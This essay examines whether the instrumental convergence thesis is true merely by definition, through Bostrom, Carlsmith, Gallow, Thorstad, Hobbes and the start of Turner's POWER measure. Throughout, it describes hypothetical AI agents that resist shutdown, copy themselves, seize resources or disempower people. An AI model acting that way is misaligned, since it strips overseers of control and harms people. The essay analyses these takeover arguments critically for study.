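# Definitions of power and resources that make instrumental convergence true by definition

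## The instrumental convergence thesis and the charge that it is trivial

An agent values a final goal for its own sake and wants an instrumental goal only as a means. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain means, such as survival, resources and power, serve almost any final goal, so an observer who knows nothing of an agent's final goals can still predict some of what it will try to get. The thesis comes from writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), where it supports the prediction that capable AI agents will seek power over people. Some critics suspect that part of the thesis is true merely because of what words like "power" mean, in which case that part can't be used to predict what agents will do.

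### From a list of drives to power

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Such systems would improve themselves, guard their goals against change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrated the argument with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources (space, time, free energy and matter).

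Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis and listed five kinds of instrumental goal. Self-preservation is useful because an agent that still exists next year can work for its goal then, and goal-content integrity is useful because the agent will do so only if it still has that goal. Cognitive enhancement improves reasoning, which leads to better decisions. Technological perfection lets the agent turn the same inputs into more of what it values. Resource acquisition is useful because, with mature technology, matter and energy can go into almost any project. Bostrom also had reservations about these goals. For instance, intelligence has drawbacks, and not every agent needs more of it. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

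Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that power plays little explicit part in either man's account. Later writers, including Carlsmith (2022) in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, introduced it. Tarsney thinks that many or all of the instrumental goals in the older accounts fit under it, because an agent must survive to have any power to pursue its goals, and resources and information give it more. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, see why a broader word is attractive, since claims about money or political influence are hard to make precise and easy to dispute. But they find that the practical meaning of the thesis remains unclear as long as "power" is ambiguous.

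### Two claims in one sentence

Bostrom's thesis is that attaining several instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success across many final goals and many situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He infers what agents are likely to do from what would help them achieve their goals.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, both take the sentence apart at that word. Gallow calls the claim about usefulness the convergent instrumental value thesis and keeps the name "instrumental convergence thesis" for the claim about pursuit. Thorstad's names are Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Plainer labels are the weak thesis and the strong thesis:

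- **Weak thesis:** certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
- **Strong thesis:** agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue those things, or would be rational to, after allowing for costs and alternatives.

The strong thesis contains an "or" because the two critics state it differently. Gallow's version is about what it would be rational for an agent to do, while Thorstad's is about what agents are likely to do. Bostrom relies on intelligence to connect the two, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons.

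Gallow uses himself as an example to show that the weak thesis does not imply the strong one. Being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth above the time it would take to secure, and he might fail anyway. Carlsmith gives a similar example. It makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The money is equally useful in both cases, and the only difference is what it takes to get it.

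Thorstad says money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. The effort and risk involved hardly affect his decision. An agent usually has more than one goal, and a means that serves one of them can interfere with the others.

One can easily slide from the weak thesis to the strong one without noticing. Thorstad quotes several recent authors who define instrumental convergence purely in terms of usefulness. Gallow points to the common phrase that an AI "will be incentivised" to get something, which can mean either that having it would be valuable or that pursuing it would be rational. He calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends a modest claim under attack and then returns to a bolder one.

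Bostrom offers an argument for closing the gap, at least for a superintelligence without rivals. Once it can build self-replicating probes, a single launch could give it access to much of the observable universe, so expansion would be worthwhile even if it valued the extra resources only slightly. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use the surplus to check repeatedly that it had made 32. He grants that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has poorer technology or faces equals. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so assuming that expansion will have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence assumes something about its desires. He seems right. Efficient probes reduce the matter and energy needed for expansion, but an agent might still object to the expansion itself, and how common such agents would be depends on what goals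 agents have.

### Utilities, rewards and probabilities over goals

Decision theory offers a way to state the gap exactly. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes an agent prefers, and in this way represents its final goals. To find the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and adds up the results:

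EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here *a* is the action, *o* runs over the outcomes, *P* is probability and *u* is utility. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest total.

In a later essay on when an AI would have reason to seize power, Carlsmith describes an employee who could try to steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a one-half chance of getting away with it, and success would mean a life on the run. Carlsmith assigns no utilities, but suppose that a successful theft has a utility of 0.9 for her, a failed one 0.1, and staying honestly in her job 0.6. The attempt then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6. It is therefore irrational for her to attempt the theft, even though she would prefer having the money and living on the run to keeping her job. Carlsmith concludes that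 whether such an attempt is rational depends on all of an agent's options and motives, and he admits that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work.

To argue that an AI would maximise expected utility, Omohundro appeals to a theorem from economics which says that any other agent is open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel without being better off. Bostrom notes that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses little if it never meets anyone who exploits them. Tarsney is sceptical of using such theorems to predict how AI will behave, but he keeps expected utility maximisation as an account of instrumental rationality because it is compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

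Some of the formal work uses a reward function instead of a utility function. In Tarsney's framework, a utility function scores the final outcome of a course of action. A reward function scores each state the agent passes through, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of these rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Alexander Turner and colleagues use reward functions and measure power as an average of the best results attainable under many of them.

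The remaining tool is a goal distribution, which assigns probabilities to the utility or reward functions an agent might have. It makes the phrase "a wide range of final goals" precise enough to use in calculations. Suppose an observer does not know how much the employee values her job. He gives probability 3/4 to the utilities above and 1/4 to a set that differs only in that her job is worth 0.3 to her. Under the second set, the theft, at 0.5, is the better choice. The observer is therefore certain that a successful theft would leave her better off by her own standards, but he gives only a 1/4 probability to her attempting it. That probability, like every result of this type, depends on the goal distribution chosen.

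### Useful "almost by definition"

Carlsmith's basic reason for expecting AI agents to seek power is that power is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives, and "indeed, it is so almost by definition". This is hard to dispute if "power" just means the ability to accomplish objectives, and Gallow remarks that on some definitions the usefulness of power becomes a tautology. But the claim would then be equally true in a world where money bought nothing and armies never won, so nobody could learn from it what a powerful agent owns or does.

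Carlsmith also insists that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim, not a conceptual one. This is consistent with his near-definitional remark, because that remark is about usefulness and the empirical claim is about behaviour. He hypothesises that an AI system which plans strategically in pursuit of goals its designers did not intend will, by default, also seek power in ways they did not intend. He describes a possible exception, a system that runs an electrical grid and schemes to send all the current to one town, but never considers a plan that involves gaining power. No definition rules out such a system. Still, he rests the hypothesis largely on the claim about usefulness, and it is fair to ask how much support a claim that is nearly true by definition can give it.

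The same worry arises for other items on the lists. Bostrom observes that the Luddite handloom weavers may have had good reasons to oppose the mechanised loom, which raised output and threatened to make their skills obsolete. He concludes that technological perfection can be a widely convergent goal only if we judge a technology's costs and benefits by the final values of the agent in question. The weavers are then no longer a counterexample, but the claim that better technology helps an agent becomes nearly true by definition, because a machine that harms the agent's ends does not count as better technology for that agent.

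Claims about resources are only partly true by definition. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both learned to take control of the objects. Carlsmith calls the blocks and ramps "resources" because what the agents did with them could matter a lot to the reward. The objects are therefore resources by definition, but nobody could have worked out from the meaning of "resource" that hiders would learn to lock a ramp inside their room.

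### What the argument about AI needs

How much the charge matters depends on how people want to use the thesis. Thorstad summarizes Carlsmith's case for catastrophe as follows. By 2070, it will be possible to build powerful AI agents, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans, and this will grow until humanity is fully disempowered, which will be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad argues that instrumental convergence supports two of these steps. It directly supports the prediction that agents will seek power, and it supports the claim that alignment is hard, because it is difficult to find useful goals that power would not serve.

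These are claims about events, and a premise that is true by definition cannot support them on its own. Such a premise has probability 1 before any observation, so taking it into account does not change the probability of any event. Predicting events also requires empirical premises, for example that control of computing hardware makes most goals easier to reach. Carlsmith makes such a claim when he writes that money, energy, computing power and social influence are, as an empirical matter, useful for a very wide variety of objectives. An opponent can test that claim, and it could turn out to be false.

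The meaning of "power" may also change between premise and conclusion. Levinstein and Rushing argue that people fear an AI that controls resources which matter to humanity. They think one can safely predict only that an AI with distant goals will try to be well placed to reach them, which may or may not involve controlling anything people need. They still put the chance that an advanced AI will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25 per cent.

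Even the strong thesis is not enough for the argument, because it leaves open how much power agents will pursue. Nearly everyone wants a salary, for example, but few people rob banks, and fewer still seek to rule the world, partly because most find the prospect unappealing. Thorstad therefore formulates a further claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain values so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

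Carlsmith's later essay describes the case in which getting from usefulness to catastrophe requires the least. A superintelligent agent that could take over the world with almost no risk, and by a great many routes, would hardly worry about failure and could probably find a route it did not mind taking. It would then only have to see some advantage in having taken over, compared with its best alternative. But "having taken over the world" is a particular state of affairs, and whether it would benefit a given agent depends on what the agent wants and how the world works.

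## What makes a claim true by definition

Someone who calls a claim trivial may mean that it restates a definition, that it can be proved from definitions, or that everybody already believes it. Only the first kind of claim is completely uninformative to a competent speaker.

"Every widow has lost a spouse" is true because of what "widow" means. Anyone who understands the word already knows this, and no census could disprove it.

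A theorem can be as certain as the claim about widows and still teach people something. If 23 people's birthdays fall independently, and with equal probability, on any of 365 days, then at least two of them probably share a birthday. The chance that all 23 birthdays differ is 365/365 × 364/365 × … × 343/365, or about 0.49, so the chance of at least one match is about 0.51. Most people who understand every word of the theorem still guess wrongly, so they learn something from the proof. But they learn nothing about the people in a particular room until they know whether the assumptions hold there. At a reunion of twins, for example, the birthdays aren't independent. Similarly, applying a theorem about power that assumes a particular goal distribution requires checking whether that assumption holds in the case at hand.

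"People die if they stop drinking" is a contingent claim, meaning that the world could have been otherwise. It is trivial in the sense that it is obvious, but it is still useful to someone planning to cross a desert. Carlsmith's statement that money and energy are useful for many objectives is probably trivial only in this sense, which is no reason to leave it out of an argument.

### What the word "poison" leaves open

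A functional definition picks a thing out by what it does. Suppose "poison" means a substance that harms organisms when small amounts of it enter their bodies. Then "poisons harm organisms" restates the definition. But the definition leaves open whether there are any poisons, since every substance might have been harmless in small amounts. It also leaves open which substances are poisons. A chemist who fully understood the word and could recognise arsenic by its chemical reactions would still have to find out what arsenic does to a person who swallows it.

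It also leaves open which organisms a given poison harms. Chocolate poisons dogs in amounts that people eat without harm. Showing that arsenic harms a wide range of organisms takes more evidence than showing that it has killed one.

Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis has a similar structure. He writes that several instrumental values "can be identified which are convergent in the sense that" they would help with many final goals in many situations. The words after "in the sense that" define "convergent", so convergent instrumental values are widely useful by definition, just as poisons are harmful by definition. But by writing "can be identified", Bostrom also claims that such values exist and that we can find out what they are. This would be false if nothing that helped with one goal helped with another. He then goes through the categories where such values "may be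 found", and his claims about those categories correspond to "arsenic is a poison".

A definition can make an existence claim of this sort trivially true. If "being well placed to achieve one's goals" counts as an instrumental value, then there is at least one convergent value no matter how the world works. Similarly, if someone used "arsenic" to mean "the powder that poisons people", the discovery that arsenic is poisonous would become a restatement of the definition. To avoid this, one has to describe the supposedly useful thing without mentioning its usefulness, which will be hard for anyone who defines "resource" as whatever is useful for most goals.

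### The dormitive virtue

Molière's play *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673) ends with a mock examination for entry to the medical profession. A doctor asks the candidate, in comic Latin, why opium makes people sleep. The candidate replies that it contains a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to put the senses to sleep, and a chorus applauds him. Hutchison explains in *Dormitive virtues, scholastic qualities, and the new philosophies* that the joke targets the late medieval doctrine of qualities. Other writers of the century made the same joke, including Pascal, who made fun of the opening virtue of a key and the attracting virtue of a hook.

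The candidate's answer fails because it is circular. *La vertu dormitive de l'opium* (2012), the text of a French lecture on causal powers, argues that anyone who says opium makes people sleep has already credited it with a dormitive virtue, so the virtue can't explain the sleep. This doesn't make the notion empty. People use it whenever they call something a sleeping drug, and it can answer other questions, such as why it is dangerous to take opium before driving.

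The same goes for power, if "power" means the ability to get one's way. If someone asks why a company wins every dispute with its suppliers, the answer "because it is powerful" explains no more than the answer Molière's candidate gave. But the same answer is useful to a supplier deciding whether to sue the company, because it implies that the supplier would probably lose.

The American philosopher C. S. Peirce partly defended the candidate's answer. In a passage reproduced in *Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009), he grants that the candidate has only replaced a predicate, "puts people to sleep", with an abstract noun. He says this is no explanation, but it is sound doctrine "that something in opium must explain the facts observed". That doctrine could be false, because patients might fall asleep only because a doctor has told them that they will, in which case bread pills would work just as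 well.

Peirce came to think that almost every really helpful step in mathematics involves this kind of abstraction, and *Extension, intension and dormitive virtue* (Legg 1999) presents it as a crucial and mostly unnoticed step in much ordinary inference. It helps partly because a noun gives investigators something to look for. Once they know that opium is a sleeping drug, they can analyse it and study how it acts on the nervous system. Chemists found morphine this way, and because they can identify it by its structure, "morphine makes people sleep" is not true by definition. "Power" can be a placeholder in the same way. Saying that an agent succeeds because it has power suggests that something about the agent, perhaps its money or its allies, explains its success, but investigators still have to find out what.

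### "Survival of the fittest"

Herbert Spencer summed up Darwin's theory of natural selection as the survival of the fittest. Critics object that "the fittest" just means the organisms that survive and reproduce, so the slogan is a tautology, a statement that is true whatever happens. *The tautology problem* (2009), a blog post, suggests that the objection dates only from about 1958, the centenary of the theory. Biologists have sometimes invited the objection by the way they define fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes C. H. Waddington, who defined the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes [eggs and sperm] to the next generation". Under this definition, the slogan nearly means that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring.

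Most philosophers of biology reply that fitness is a propensity, a probabilistic tendency to survive and reproduce. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and an organism can be fit even if bad luck kills it before it reproduces. Fragility depends on the molecular structure of the glass, and fitness depends on how an organism's traits suit its environment. For example, a biologist can record hares' coat colour, the snow cover and the eyesight of the local hawks without counting survivors. She can then predict that white hares will leave more offspring than brown ones, and this prediction could turn out to be false.

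The reply works well for claims about particular traits such as white coats, but less well for the slogan. In one early version of the definition, an organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it has a probability above one half of leaving more offspring. Under the general principle of natural selection, the fitter organism will probably have more descendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the tautology dissolves because a propensity does not guarantee its result. The definition does separate fitness from actual success, but it already contains the "probably", so the only thing left to discover is whether more offspring will mean more descendants later on.

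Sometimes an organism that has more offspring won't leave more descendants. A bird that hatches too many chicks may lose them all because there is too little food for each. Variation in the number of offspring matters too. Suppose one organism has 2 offspring every year, while another has 1 in odd years and 3 in even years, and the offspring breed the next year in the same pattern. Both average 2 a year, but after the first two years the first organism has 2 × 2 = 4 grandchildren and the second has 1 × 3 = 3.

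The philosopher Robert Brandon allows for such cases by subtracting a correction from the expected number of offspring:

A(O, E) = Σ P(Q) × Q − f(E, σ²)

Here *A* is the fitness of organism *O* in environment *E*, *Q* runs over the numbers of offspring it might have, and *P(Q)* is its propensity to have that number. The correction *f* is some function of the environment and of the variance σ², which measures how much the number of offspring varies. Brandon does not say what *f* is, because biologists can specify it only once they know the details of a case. The list of factors in *f* may also be endless, since every reproductive strategy invites counter-strategies from competitors. While *f* is unspecified, the general principle has no definite content. If a biologist chose *f* afterwards so that whichever organisms had left more offspring counted as fitter, the principle would again be a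 tautology.

Pence and Ramsey have since offered a definition with no blank to fill in. They measure fitness by the long-run growth of all an organism's possible lines of descent, which handles the known counterexamples. But this links fitness to descendants even more tightly, so the general principle now looks like a theorem, if it is true at all. Elliott Sober accepts that the principle is a necessary truth and thinks it can still help to explain what happens. That seems right, since the birthday theorem also helps to explain why two pupils in a class share a birthday. The explanation still depends on facts about the pupils, and in biology it depends on which organisms are fitter and why.

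Biologists also have a practical reason to want a way of recognising fitness without counting offspring. Suppose they estimate from earlier generations that two populations reproduce in a ratio of 7 to 3, but in the next generation the ratio is 5 to 5. Either the estimate of their fitness was wrong or the difference was due to chance, which biologists call drift. Earlier counts can't show which, because the 7 to 3 ratio may itself have been due to chance. Biologists have to examine how well the organisms' traits equip them for their environment. This is hard to do in general, because nobody has a good way of listing or weighing all the problems that an environment poses.

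Leigh Van Valen proposed a more drastic remedy. He defined fitness by control of energy, so the fitter of two communities is the one that controls more energy. Whether fitter communities also leave more descendants then becomes an open question that can be tested. But the definition has trouble with communities that improve by becoming more efficient, so it may leave out some of what biologists wanted "fitness" to cover.

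### Three questions for a definition

The same difficulties can arise for any definition of power or resources, and three questions help to bring them out.

1. Could the thesis be false with the definition held fixed? It could not if "power" means whatever serves an agent's goals. It is important to hold the definition fixed because a defender who meets a counterexample can always reply that the useless thing was not really power. Some of Bostrom's claims clearly could be false. He allows that an agent might change its own final goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, and that a program which can copy itself may have little need to protect any particular copy. The usefulness of keeping one's goals, or of preserving oneself, therefore depends on circumstances. A theorem cannot be false, but one can still ask whether actual agents satisfy its assumptions.

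2. Can a thing be recognised as power or a resource before its uses are known? A chemist can identify arsenic before anyone swallows it, and anybody can see that a hare is white before the hawks arrive. If an observer has to find out which goals a thing serves before calling it a resource, then calling it one gives her no help in predicting which agents will want it.

3. Does the thesis say anything about named things such as energy or money? A person who knows only that there are poisons doesn't know which bottle to leave on the shelf. Likewise, an observer could be certain that some things help with most goals and still have no idea whether a given agent will go after electricity, dollars or seats on a committee.

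## Power as the ability to achieve one's own goals

People often explain power by saying that powerful people can get what they want. Gallow uses a definition of this kind to show how easily the weak thesis can become a tautology. His argument runs as follows:

1. Power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs.
2. An ability that costs nothing is never a disadvantage, because anything that made it a disadvantage would be a cost.
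3. The ability to pursue your ends effectively is instrumentally valuable.
4. Therefore, it would be instrumentally valuable to have more power.

Suppose an agent's best available plan has an expected utility of 0.6. If she gains an ability at no cost, she can still carry out the same plan, so her best expected utility can't fall below 0.6. It will rise above 0.6 only if the ability makes a better plan possible. An ability that counts as power does this by definition, since an ability counts as power only if it is effective for her ends.

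The words "without incurring costs" exclude many abilities. A bank clerk who learns the combination of the vault can now open it, but robbers also have a reason to threaten her, and she may be worse off than before. On this definition she hasn't gained power, because the ability came with a cost, so her case can't count against the claim that power is always useful.

Gallow finds the conclusion uninteresting because power with no drawbacks is valuable only in the sense that birthday candles with no drawbacks are. If an agent gives up nothing by getting, storing or ignoring candles, having them can't make it worse off, and they would help if it ever wanted to decorate a cake. The same is true of the ability to dance the Macarena, if it has no drawbacks. This doesn't imply that a superintelligent AI will, by default, carry birthday candles and dance the Macarena. The comparison is slightly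 unfair because an agent may have no use for candles, whereas power in this sense always helps the agent get something it wants, though only because the definition excludes abilities that don't.

The strong thesis still doesn't follow, because an ability that has no drawbacks once acquired, such as fluency in Mandarin, can take a lot of time and money to gain. One could stretch "cost-free" to cover the acquisition as well, so that the agent gives up no time, money or alternatives. A rational agent would then have no reason to refuse more power, and even the strong thesis would be nearly a tautology. But it would apply only when the agent gives up nothing to gain power, which would rarely be true of an AI that had to take something from unwilling people.

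### Power when the ends are unknown

With Gallow's definition held fixed, the weak thesis could not be false, even if every ability cost something and nobody had any power.

An observer also has to know an agent's goals to recognise its power in this sense, because the goals determine which abilities are effective means and what counts as a drawback. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. For this agent, power is a quick way to the store and back, and stopping to hoard resources would only delay the milk. He also imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to kill itself. For that agent, the means of destroying itself are power, and a bunker that protected it from all harm would be an obstacle.

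Understood this way, the thesis gives no reason to expect agents to want money, computers or a longer life. Both of Gallow's agents want "power", but they don't converge on anything. Similarly, a town planner can't work out which roads will be crowded from the fact that all travellers want to move towards their own destinations. Tarsney accepts that, on one natural understanding, power is the ability to bring about what you desire. But he wants to predict the behaviour of agents whose goals he doesn't know, so he adopts definitions on which an agent's power does not depend on its goals.

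Gallow adds that if an AI's power is defined relative to its ends, there is no reason to think that its power and humanity's are zero-sum. For example, if an AI is fetching milk for a thirsty person, a shorter route to the shop is good for both of them.

### Hobbes's two definitions

Political theorists distinguish power to do something from power over someone. A woman alone on an island may have the power to catch fish, but she has power over nobody. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave two definitions of power that differ in a similar way.

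In the chapter *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness* of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defines a man's power as his "present means" to obtain "some future apparent good". An apparent good is whatever seems good to the man himself, so this is power to achieve his own ends. Hobbes treats harmful possessions much as Gallow's definition treats the clerk's knowledge, though he does not require power to be free of drawbacks. Riches joined with liberality are power because they win friends and servants. Without liberality they are not power, because they don't defend their owner and they expose him to envy, "as a prey".

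Much of the chapter nevertheless makes empirical claims. Hobbes says that nobility is power only in commonwealths where it has privileges, and that an able commander is very valuable in wartime but not in peace. He also says that riches, reputation and friends are means to acquire more, so that having power leads to having more of it. One could test this early claim about the usefulness of particular things by tracking how rich and poor families fare over time.

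*The Elements of Law*, which Hobbes wrote about a decade earlier, also starts by listing what power consists of: the faculties of body and mind, and what people acquire by using them, such as riches, authority, friendship and good fortune. Hobbes then observes that one man's power resists and hinders the effects of another's. He concludes that power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another", and that equal opposing powers destroy each other.

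A small calculation shows what this adds. Suppose two rivals have strengths of 7 and 5. The first has an excess of 2 over the second, and the second has an excess of −2 over the first. If both become stronger by 3, each can lift heavier stones than before, but the excesses are still 2 and −2. In general, if the strengths are *a* and *b*, then

(a − b) + (b − a) = 0

A gain in excess for one rival is therefore always a loss for the other, whatever either wants and however the world works. But this definition no longer guarantees that power is useful. A farmer gains nothing by being stronger than a neighbour who leaves him alone, unless he wants something from the neighbour or fears what the neighbour may do later.

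If power is defined as the means to one's ends, it is useful by definition, but one agent may gain it without others losing any. Defining power as an excess over others makes one agent's gain another's loss, though the agent may have no use for what it gains. The argument that AI agents will seek power because it is useful, and that people will lose power as a result, requires both that power be useful and that one agent's gain be another's loss. Neither definition supplies both, and switching between them partway through the argument would be an equivocation.

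### How Hobbes gets from one to the other

In *Thomas Hobbes*, the political scientist James Read (1991) compares the two passages and asks why Hobbes thought that power in practice was only an excess. Nothing in the *Leviathan* definition requires one person to gain at another's expense. The wording of *The Elements of Law* also suggests that Hobbes relies on a further premise, that people's powers conflict, because he writes that power is an excess "because" men's powers hinder one another.

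In *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that men become enemies if they desire the same thing and cannot both enjoy it. He names three causes of quarrel: competition for gain, diffidence (distrust) and glory. As Read points out, only glory sets people against each other by definition, because Hobbes defines it as a passion that comes from imagining one's own power to be above a rival's. People can often become richer by farming or trading without making anyone poorer. Safety is even less competitive, since peace makes everyone safer. But where people cannot trust each other to keep agreements, each has reason to strike first, so even those who want only to be safe may end up fighting.

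Compatible aims can also lead to conflict because of the methods people use. In Read's example, two people could both have leisure, but if one gets it by enslaving the other, the other loses it.

Hobbes still describes power as relative even in a peaceful state. He says that the power of subjects vanishes in the presence of the sovereign's, although he also says a monarch's riches and power arise only from those of his subjects. Read explains this by pointing out that command runs one way. A subject does not command the sovereign who commands him, so power over others is unequal even when both are becoming richer and safer.

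The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson explained the step differently. In *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962), he argued that Hobbes relied on an unstated postulate that every man's power opposes every other man's. Carmichael's *C.B. Macpherson's "Hobbes"* (1983) explains that Macpherson thought Hobbes needed a particular model of society to derive this postulate. *Possessive individualism* (2011), a blog post, lists Macpherson's models as customary or status society, simple market society and possessive market society. In a possessive market society, which resembles what Marx and Weber called capitalism, people buy and sell labour. Macpherson could point to Hobbes's remark that a man's value is his price, or "so much as would be given for the use of his power".

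Carmichael suspects that Macpherson's reasoning was roughly that if all men want to buy the use of other men's powers or sell the use of their own, they all compete over the price, and so all their powers oppose one another. Carmichael objects that this assumes the universal market in power that Macpherson was trying to find in Hobbes. He also finds no direct evidence of such universal opposition in *Leviathan*.

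The texts seem to support Carmichael. Hobbes does describe natural power as "the eminence of the faculties of body or mind", but a person can stand out above others without reducing their faculties. In the same chapter he calls the sciences small power because they are "not eminent" and so go unacknowledged, which suggests that eminence partly means being noticed. He also counts friends and servants as power because they are "strengths united", and he thinks the greatest human power combines the powers of most men, so in these cases people's powers add up instead of cancelling out.

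The sentence in *The Elements of Law* is better evidence for Macpherson, but Carmichael notes that it mentions only the power of one man and "another", which could describe a duel or a lawsuit rather than a struggle of each against all. An earlier book also may not show what Hobbes assumed in a later one. Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, uses *The Elements of Law* only as evidence of Hobbes's early view. Read agrees that Hobbes's ideas changed in many respects, but thinks the earlier sentence accurately describes the state of nature in *Leviathan*, where there is no government.

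Carmichael thinks that quarrels over gain, safety and glory also occur under a government, but that effective law limits them. In his view, everyone's power opposes everyone else's only where such law is missing or has collapsed. He and Macpherson therefore disagree about which social condition sets men's powers against one another, but neither derives the opposition from the definition of power alone.

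### From achieving goals to disempowering people

Arguments about AI sometimes also shift from what an agent can achieve to what others lose. Turner and colleagues measure power as the ability to achieve goals, but they conjecture from their theorems that agents which act optimally will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

Thorstad would not be surprised if AI agents tried to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals. But he argues that we can't conclude they will disempower humanity until we know what those goals are and what would count as satisfying them. An agent might seek the best possible position from which to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three notions of human disempowerment and argues that many forms of it could fall well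 short of an existential catastrophe.

The objection succeeds against anyone who equates seeking power with disempowering people. It is less reassuring about any particular goal, even one that sounds harmless. An agent that wanted above all to save the whales might decide to stop all shipping, and people who depend on shipping would then lose a good deal of power. Whether it did so would depend on facts about whales and shipping, and on the agent's other values.

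Tarsney uses an example to show how much the power to achieve one's goals can differ from power over others. Several people are ordering a pizza together. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested different toppings, the rest would agree. Each person can therefore bring about any possible order with certainty. Tarsney calls this absolute power over what they order, and no one has it at anyone else's expense.

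In the example, a person's power is what they could do given how the others would actually respond. If power instead meant what a person could bring about no matter what the others did, it would be logically impossible for two people to both have absolute power. If Ann could guarantee mushrooms whatever Bob did, and Bob could guarantee no mushrooms whatever Ann did, they could both try, and the pizza would have to arrive with and without mushrooms. This stronger kind of power is not always useful. Ann already gets any pizza she asks for, so being able to overrule her friends would help her only if they might stop deferring to her. Hobbes's worry about trust is relevant here, because an agent that can't rely on other people's goodwill has a reason to want power that doesn't depend on it.

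Tarsney does not think most situations are like the pizza order. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, he finds it plausible that power is at least partly rivalrous, because one agent can secure the outcome it wants only if the others can't stop it. An agent that seeks power will then also, to some extent, seek to disempower others. He leaves the question of when disempowering others is a convergent instrumental goal to future work.

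This reply needs a further premise about how the agents' goals conflict. Two people who want different toppings and refuse to compromise can still order two pizzas. They become rivals only if satisfying one prevents satisfying the other, perhaps because they can afford only one pizza. Hobbes includes this condition when he says that the two men cannot both enjoy the thing they want. Even rivals may do better to bargain than to fight, so showing that an agent would choose to disempower its rival requires another premise.

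In a passage that Gallow quotes, Bostrom offers premises of this sort for superintelligent AI. Even an agent that wanted only to calculate the decimals of π would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats. Humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources. These two reasons resemble Hobbes's competition and diffidence, and they depend on the agent's goal and circumstances. The decimals of π never end, so the agent could always use more hardware. An agent that only had to deliver a quart of milk could finish long before it ran short of physical resources or people became a threat to it.

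## Power as average optimal value

If power means the ability to achieve one's own goals, measuring an agent's power requires knowing what it wants. One way around this is to average how well the agent could do under each of many possible goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define such a measure in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* and write it as POWER to distinguish it from the everyday word.

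### Markov decision processes

The measure applies to a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of an agent acting in an environment. For example, the agent could be a robot that moves through a building in steps. At each step it is in one state (a room) and chooses an action (a door). Transition probabilities give the chance that each action leads to each next state. A door might jam one time in ten, for instance, and leave the robot where it was. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present room and the chosen door, not on how the robot got there.

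The reward function represents the robot's goal. If the goal is to guard the archive, the reward might be 1 in the archive and 0 everywhere else. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 1/2, a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. A policy is a rule for choosing a door in each room.

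Turner and colleagues describe the environment without a reward function, so they can combine the same environment with many different goals. They don't model other agents separately. If a guard locks some of the doors in a building, his behaviour is part of the transition probabilities. POWER therefore measures power to do things rather than power over others, and Turner and colleagues leave open when seeking it would disempower others.

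### From one goal to many

The optimal value of a state, for one reward function *R*, is the most reward an agent can expect from that state if it follows the best policy:

V\*(s, γ) = max E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Here *s₀* is the present state *s*, *s₁* is the next one, and so on. Suppose the robot is in a hall with doors to two offices, and it will stay for good in whichever office it enters. Its goal assigns 0.2 to the hall, 0.9 to office A and 0.4 to office B. If γ = 1/2, the later steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The best policy is to enter office A, so the optimal value of the hall is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1.

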